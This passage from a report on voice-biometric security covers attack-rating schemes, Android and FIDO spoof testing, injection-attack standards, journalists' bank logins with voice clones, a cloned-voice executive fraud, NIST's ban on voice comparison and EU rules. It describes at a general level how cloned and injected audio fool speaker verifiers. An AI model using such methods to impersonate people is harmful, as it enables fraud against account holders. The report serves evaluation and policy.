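The two columns differ because one expert can do the work and then share the file. FIDO leaves out this distinction to keep its levels simple. The omission matters little for a silicone mask, since each new victim needs a new mask, but it can be badly misleading for a master voice, because the attack would still rank as Level C even after anyone could download and play the file.

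FIDO also assumes that an attacker can easily buy the product and study it, so it doesn't score knowledge of the product or access to it. This makes sense for a phone, but less so for a bank that keeps its verifier on its own servers, where getting a copy may be the hardest part of the attack. The same verifier could therefore deserve different ratings in the two settings.

Rating attacks by effort identifies the easiest attack that the evaluators could get to work, which a bank can compare with the attackers it expects. An error rate only measures how often one set of attacks worked. If evaluators break one product in an afternoon with a free cloning tool, and another only after three weeks with a copy of the model, that difference matters more to most banks than whether either attack succeeded 10% or 20% of the time.

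The scores depend on judgement and can change quickly. Once someone publishes working code, an attack that needed an expert may need only a layman. The certificate would then be out of date, even though the product had not changed. A certifier can reduce this problem by recording the score for each factor, so that others can see which have changed and revise the total.

### Android's search for the weakest point

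Google's rules require Android phone makers to look for the strongest version of an attack before measuring how often it works. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* divides the evaluation into a calibration phase and a test phase.

For face recognition, the tester holds a printed photo in front of the phone and moves it up, down and sideways in steps of ten degrees. The tester may also bend the photo at the cheeks, change the lighting or smudge the lens. In the test phase, the tester uses the position that unlocked the phone most reliably, called the calibrated position, for at least ten attempts on each of at least ten enrolled people.

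Android sets out this procedure for faces, irises and fingerprints, but gives only brief instructions for voice. The tester plays good recordings of the target, and separately asks people of different genders and accents to listen to the target and try to mimic the voice. There is no calibration phase, and no mention of cloned or perturbed speech. Android also tells makers to devise a reasonable test when new attacks appear, and this general rule should cover cloning by now.

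The calibration step would suit voice biometrics well. A laboratory could try several cloning tools, loudspeakers, distances and volumes on a few people, then use the most successful combination for the main test. In the AdvSV experiments, the choice of devices alone nearly doubled one attack's success rate.

The laboratory would also search for the level and kind of noise at which attacks succeed most often, rather than testing at 20, 10 and 0 dB because a rule lists them. A perturbation may well succeed most often in a quiet room, while a clone that has to get past a countermeasure might do best in light traffic noise.

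The main test needs fresh attempts, because the best result in a small trial is often partly luck. Suppose ten set-ups all have a true success rate of 10%, and the laboratory tries each one 20 times. There is a 76% chance that at least one will show a success rate of 20% or more. Reporting that figure would make the product look at least twice as weak as it is.

Android's strongest biometric class allows spoofs an overall success rate of up to 7%, but up to 40% for any single type of spoof, although Android strongly recommends a limit of 7% for each type too. An attacker would choose the type that works most often, so FIDO's limit, which applies to every type, is the better rule.

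Android also leaves out attempts in which the phone doesn't get enough data to try a match, at least for faces, irises and fingerprints. In the earlier example of 200 noisy clones, this would give a success rate of 25% instead of the 5% under FIDO's rules, so a rule that limits the success rate of attacks also has to specify which attempts count.

### Tests for injected audio

A countermeasure that has learned to recognise loudspeakers can do very well in all of these tests and still fail when an attacker injects a file. AdvSV's baseline detector had this weakness.

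The European standards body CEN approved a separate method for injection attacks in October 2024. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) is a technical specification (CEN/TS 18099) that is provisional for its first three years. It covers how the attacker gets into the system as well as the fake data. According to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, the method has three levels of attack, and testers can apply it to voice as well as faces.

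Laboratories have tested face products first. Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* reports that a product from iProov, a face-verification company, passed a test by the laboratory Ingenium Biometrics at the "High" level. FIDO's own rules on injection apply only to face verification. They require the vendor to document its protections and the laboratory to check the documents, but they do not require the laboratory to attempt an attack.

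The CEN specification is the starting point for an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456. France's standards body proposed the project in October 2024, and a working group circulated a first draft in April 2025. Schuckers listed the standard as still under development in June 2026. The timetable in the original proposal, ISO's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), runs to July 2027.

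The proposal includes two kinds of defence. One tries to block the route by which attack audio enters the system, by detecting software that poses as a microphone or by securing the connection between the microphone and the server. The other examines the audio, by looking for signs of manipulation or by asking the speaker for something unpredictable, such as a random phrase. A random phrase is a weaker defence for voice than it used to be, because a synthesiser that can say any words can also say the requested phrase.

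Adversarial audio complicates the division between standards. According to a passage of ISO/IEC 19989 that FIDO quotes, evaluators consider an attack on captured data only if it exploits the behaviour of the recognition algorithm, for example a weakness in it. Other attacks on the data belong to general IT security. On a plain reading, the biometric standard would cover an injected perturbation, which exploits the algorithm, but not a stolen recording injected by the same route. A laboratory could easily test one kind of attack and assume that somebody else had tested the other.

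### Audio played into a telephone call

Neither the scope of ISO/IEC 30107-3 nor the proposed scope of ISO/IEC 25456 mentions telephone calls. Playing audio from a loudspeaker into a phone is a presentation attack if the phone's microphone counts as the capture device, while feeding an audio file into an internet call is an injection attack.

A bank can build checks into its own app to detect a false microphone, but on a call it can't control the software on the caller's phone or computer, or secure the connection from the microphone. It can use only the audio, any random phrase it asks the caller to say, and whatever information the phone network provides about the call.

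A laboratory can avoid the classification problem by testing both routes over a real phone network and reporting the results separately. Kassis and Hengartner have already shown, using calls placed by computer, that the injected route is practical. A bank that authenticates callers by voice should ask for this test, because a letter covering only attacks with a loudspeaker and an iPhone is little evidence of how the system would handle a caller who uses neither.

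## Deployed systems and the rules that govern them

Journalists have tested working systems by telephone, using clones of their own voices. In February 2023, Joseph Cox of Vice's technology site Motherboard got into his Lloyds Bank account by phone with clips from a commercial cloning service. The bank's system rejected his first clips but accepted new ones after he had the service read longer passages to make the speech sound more natural. The bank also asked for his date of birth, which an attacker could often find out.

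In March 2023, Nick Evershed of Guardian Australia passed the voice check at Centrelink, the Australian government's benefits service, using his customer reference number and a voice clone made from about four minutes of his own speech. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal fooled the voice system at Chase, an American bank, that spring. In November 2024, the BBC's Shari Vahl did the same at two British banks, Santander and Halifax. None of these attacks required an adversarial perturbation or any knowledge of the verifier.

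Halifax belongs to the same group as Lloyds, so the group was still using voice login 21 months after Cox's article. Two large suppliers have since left the market. Microsoft scheduled the retirement of Azure's speaker recognition, which the FakeBob team attacked, for September 2025. Amazon scheduled the end of support for the voice service that Kassis and Hengartner tested for May 2026. Companies drop products for many reasons, so neither decision is good evidence that attacks were causing losses.

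ABA Banking Journal (2024), an American trade magazine, reported that voice had a reputation as one of the most vulnerable biometrics, and that senators had asked leading financial institutions how they planned to counter deepfake voice fraud.

### What a reported bypass can establish

Each of these tests shows that a clone could pass a particular system when it was tested. None of them gives a success rate, because nobody counts the attempts. Four published successes could come from four attempts or from hundreds. Journalists who fail to get past a bank's system may have nothing to publish, so nearly all the published cases are successes.

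The journalists also had advantages that many attackers lack. They attacked their own accounts, so they could make clean recordings and already knew the answers to any other questions.

A bank's statement that it has seen no voice-cloning fraud is weak evidence that none has occurred. If a clone passes, the bank records an ordinary successful login. It finds out only if the customer later complains, and even then its investigators may not be able to tell which check failed. A bank that keeps its call recordings could reduce this uncertainty by running newer spoof detectors on the calls that led to disputed payments, though it would still miss any clone the detectors can't recognise.

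### Frauds on people

Many voice-cloning frauds never involve a speaker verifier. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), fraudsters took €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's biggest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo. The scheme began in February with a WhatsApp message to Fideuram's chairman that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive. A caller using the cloned voice of a senior partner at a law firm then confirmed the request, and the chairman told his finance department to make the transfers.

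Reuters' sources said roughly €53 million had been recovered and about €36 million was still missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained. They mention no automatic voice check. The cloned voice had to convince one person, the chairman, who was expecting a call about an urgent deal. The finance department then acted on his genuine instruction.

The fraud therefore provides no evidence about how often clones pass speaker verification. Testing a bank's verifier in noise or under attack would not have prevented it, though requiring someone to call the law firm back on a known number might have. The same applies to an earlier Italian case, in which fraudsters imitated a minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to transfer nearly €1 million, which was later recovered.

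Press reports and fraud statistics often label both kinds of case "deepfake voice fraud". A regulator who used such a total to justify a test for voice login would count many losses that the test could not affect.

### The US ban on voice comparison

The clearest official decision on voice authentication is an American rule against it. SP 800-63B-4, the authentication volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), states: "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used."

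Other biometrics remain allowed under conditions. Capitalised "SHALL" marks a requirement and "SHOULD" a recommendation, and the difference matters here:

- An agency must combine a biometric with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key that holds a secret. It must also always offer an alternative that uses no biometrics.
- The false match rate (FMR), which is the FAR for a single comparison, must be 1 in 10,000 or better against zero-effort impostors. This applies to every demographic group, with sex and skin tone considered where they affect performance.
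- The system should refuse fewer than 5% of genuine comparisons.
- The share of presentation attacks that the whole system accepts (the IAPAR) should be below 0.07, or 7%.
- The threshold must be fixed. On a plain reading, this rules out a product that becomes more lenient in noisy places.

The requirements for biometrics do not include a test at any noise level. Noise comes up only in the explanation of why a biometric system needs a threshold.

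The limits on repeated attempts help explain the rule about physical authenticators. A system with adequate spoof detection may allow ten failures in a row. It must then wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt and switch the biometric off after 100 failures. The last 90 attempts would therefore take at least 45 minutes.

| Attempts | Chance of success at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 | Chance of success at an IAPAR of 7% |
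|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 52% |
| 100 | 1% | 99.9% |

Assuming independent attempts, these figures show that a system can meet every numerical requirement in the guideline and still be quite easy to spoof. The main protection is that the attacker also needs the victim's phone or key.

### Why voice and not faces

Temoshok and colleagues give reasons for limiting the use of biometrics of any kind. The false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". Comparing biometric samples gives a probability, whereas a password or key either matches or doesn't. Biometric characteristics are not secrets, since people can often obtain them online or without consent. A user can't easily replace a compromised characteristic, because the technology for revoking stored references is not widely available. Central storage also creates privacy risks.

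All of these reasons also apply to faces and fingerprints, which remain allowed, so they don't explain why voice is the only common biometric that is banned. NIST's examples even include pictures of faces, fingerprints left on objects and photographs of irises, but no recordings of voices. The ban is listed in the change log without a reason.

The most likely reason NIST prohibited voice biometrics is cheap voice cloning, although this is an inference. During the revision, EPIC, an American privacy group, warned NIST that AI was making both face and voice biometrics easier to spoof. NIST required spoof detection for faces but prohibited voice.

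Even without the ban, an agency would struggle to make a voice check over an ordinary phone call comply. If the comparison takes place on a central server, the system must authenticate the sensor or the user's device before capturing the sample and protect its connection to the server. The agency can't do either for an ordinary call.

### What changed after the last consultation

The ban does not appear in the last public draft, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2024). Several other rules on biometrics also changed between that draft and the final text:

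| | August 2024 draft | July 2025 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Voice comparison | No ban | Prohibited |
| Spoof detection | Recommended | Required for faces, recommended for irises and fingerprints |
| IAPAR | Below 15%, recommended | Below 7%, recommended |
| Attack testing under ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Required | Recommended, together with a security evaluation |

The draft received about 2,000 comments in 45 days (NIST, 2025). It contained no ban, so commenters could not object to one. Their comments on attack testing are still useful because they describe problems that would affect any pass mark for voice.

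FaceTec, which sells face-liveness software, argued in its response, *NIST 800-63-4.2pd*, that a 15% limit was "effectively meaningless", and wanted a limit of zero. Once attackers find a method that works, they will keep using it, so the success rate among real attacks will rise above the rate in the test. FaceTec has a commercial interest in strict rules, but its argument about attackers is right, and it also applies to a 7% limit.

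A limit of zero would not solve the problem, because no finite test can prove that the true rate is zero, and attackers would concentrate on methods outside the test. Alongside laboratory testing, FaceTec offers a standing reward of up to $600,000 to anyone who can defeat its product. The advantage is that outsiders choose the attacks, though the company reports the results itself.

In *Brief comments on 63B-4*, Bringer (2024) questioned whether counting successes is useful at all. Bringer argued that existing tests miss the vulnerabilities of state-of-the-art products, and asked NIST to require security evaluations, in which an evaluator looks for weaknesses. The final text refers to the two ISO/IEC standards Bringer named, 19792 and 19989. But NIST made the whole provision a recommendation, so agencies now have no firm duty to test resistance to presentation attacks by either method.

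There is a reasonable case against the ban. It judges every voice product by the general weakness of the technology, so it treats a vendor whose product stopped all 1,800 attacks in a laboratory test the same as one whose product stops none. Voice is also convenient for people who can't easily see a screen or use their hands. Allowing voice only with a physical authenticator, as the rules do for other biometrics, would have kept some of that convenience.

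One argument for the ban is that agencies don't need voice, because they have to offer a non-biometric method anyway. Another is that a ban doesn't depend on a test that new cloning tools may make out of date. The ban seems defensible for a government that has to set one rule for many agencies, but it would have been more convincing if NIST had published its reasons.

### Who has to follow NIST

The guideline applies to people who log in to US government systems over a network. It excludes national security systems unless the officials in charge approve its use, and it doesn't cover physical access, such as a voice-controlled door in a federal building. Private organisations may follow it voluntarily, so its ban on voice login does not make the practice illegal at an American bank.

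NIST's digital identity guidelines can still affect private vendors through certification. The Kantara Initiative, an industry body, certifies identity services against criteria based on the guidelines. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that Kantara has published criteria for SP 800-63B-4. If these criteria follow the NIST text closely, a service that compares voices can't pass, however well it performs in noise.

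### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to their use. It puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which Article 15 requires to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers ordinary faults and deliberate attacks in separate paragraphs, a division similar to the one in the evidence. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise in their environment. Background noise fits easily into this category. Article 15(5) covers attempts to exploit a system's vulnerabilities and requires measures, where appropriate, against several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. A developer who showed only that a voice system worked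 in street noise would have addressed Article 15(4) but not Article 15(5).

Most voice login falls outside both, however. The high-risk uses in Annex III include remote biometric identification, which means finding out who somebody is, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The annex expressly excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. A bank's speaker verifier is such a system, so Article 15 imposes no duty on it.

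The words "sole purpose" matter because a call-centre product might use the same audio to check the caller's identity and to infer whether the caller is angry or lying. Emotion recognition is separately listed as high-risk, so that function would need its own analysis. Software that searches many calls for a particular person's voice is closer to identification than to verification.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties on listed systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for Annex III systems. Developers of those systems need to check the current consolidated text for the date, but the duties do not apply to simple voice login under either date.

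### When a noise test could count as proof

EU law often leaves technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have worked on separate drafts for accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) and for cybersecurity (prEN 18282).

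A fixed-noise test could acquire legal force most directly through a harmonised standard on robustness. If such a standard specified noise tests for voice systems, passing them could give a high-risk product a presumption of conformity with the robustness requirement in Article 15. Both drafts are meant for many kinds of AI, though, so they are unlikely to list decibel levels for speech. Without such a standard, a developer can still include noise results in the technical file as evidence, but they carry no automatic legal weight.

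Voice products may also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which covers hardware and software sold in the EU. As adopted, it applies in full from 11 December 2027. It lists biometric readers as "important" products, in the category for identity management and access control. The maker of such a reader may assess its own product only if the maker fully applies harmonised standards or an accepted equivalent. Otherwise an outside body must take part in the assessment.

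A door panel that recognises voices is the clearest example of a voice biometric reader. A banking app does not become an important product just by including voice login, because the category depends on a product's core function. A verifier that a bank builds and runs only for itself may not count as a product on the market.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer has to assess a product's security risks and sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. "Exploitable" means that an adversary could use the weakness effectively under practical conditions, so playback experiments are legally relevant. A perturbation that works only as a digital file may not be a practical threat to a sealed door panel, but one that works through a loudspeaker in a noisy street probably is. Good results against ordinary impostors at 20, 10 and 0 dB would not show whether such an attack is possible.

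Voice login in a payment app has to meet the EU's rules on strong customer authentication, set out in Delegated Regulation 2018/389. These require two independent factors and, for biometrics, a "very low probability" that the device or software accepts an unauthorised person. The regulation doesn't define "very low" with a figure, and its wording doesn't exclude unauthorised people who deliberately try to fool the system.

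| System in the EU | Relevant rule | What a fixed-noise test could support |
|---|---|---|
| Voice login that only confirms a claimed identity | Outside the AI Act's biometric high-risk list | No duty under Article 15 to prove |
| Identification of people by voice at a distance | AI Act, Article 15 | Robustness to the environment, but not resistance to attack |
| Voice reader sold for access control | Cyber Resilience Act | Reliable operation in noise, but little about exploitable weaknesses |
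| Voice login in a payment app | Payment authentication rules | Low acceptance of ordinary impostors in noise |

None of these rules specifies a signal-to-noise ratio. A bank or public body could still require a noise test in a contract. Chinese payment apps have a written test to follow, but its noise limits are only recommendations.

### Hong Kong's supervised trials

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking regulator, runs a sandbox in which banks try out generative AI under its guidance before putting it into use. The second round began in October 2025 and included a strand on detecting deepfake fraud.

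A year later, Ping An Digital Bank completed its trial of a system that checks selfies for forged or synthetic faces. The bank's chief executive reported a detection accuracy of over 96%, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Ping An Digital Bank Completes HKMA’s Second GenA.I. Sandbox Cohort* (2026), but this figure is not evidence of how well such systems detect fake voices.

HSBC also tested deepfake detection in the sandbox, alongside a sign-language translator. 信報財經新聞's *滙豐香港成功試驗兩項針對客戶體驗及防騙能力用例* gives no results and does not specify whether the fakes were images, video or speech.

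Readers can also learn little from a single accuracy number such as the 96% figure. Ping An's supplier, OneConnect, gives figures for its wider business in 千龙网's *金融壹账通携手平安数字银行完成香港金管局GenA.I.沙盒测试，以“AI对抗AI”提升反深度伪造能力* (2026). Clients in mainland China have used its visual anti-fraud technology more than 90 million times, and it has blocked more than 20,000 attacks, or about one in every 4,500 checks.

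Suppose that one selfie in 4,500 is fake, and that a detector is right 96% of the time on both genuine and fake images. In 4,500 checks, it would probably catch the one fake, but it would also flag about 180 genuine customers. A detector that accepted everyone would be 99.98% accurate. The real share of fakes is unknown because OneConnect can count only the attacks it blocked, but the problem remains unless fakes are very common.

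Supervision has advantages over a laboratory certificate. The bank tests the detector in its own login process, and the regulator can ask questions that a vendor would prefer to avoid. But neither the bank nor its supplier has published how many fakes were used, which tools made them, what share of genuine customers the detector refused, or whether anyone adapted the attacks to the detector. The HKMA could require participants to publish at least the separate rates of fakes accepted and genuine customers refused, since a bank must already have counted both to calculate the detector's accuracy.
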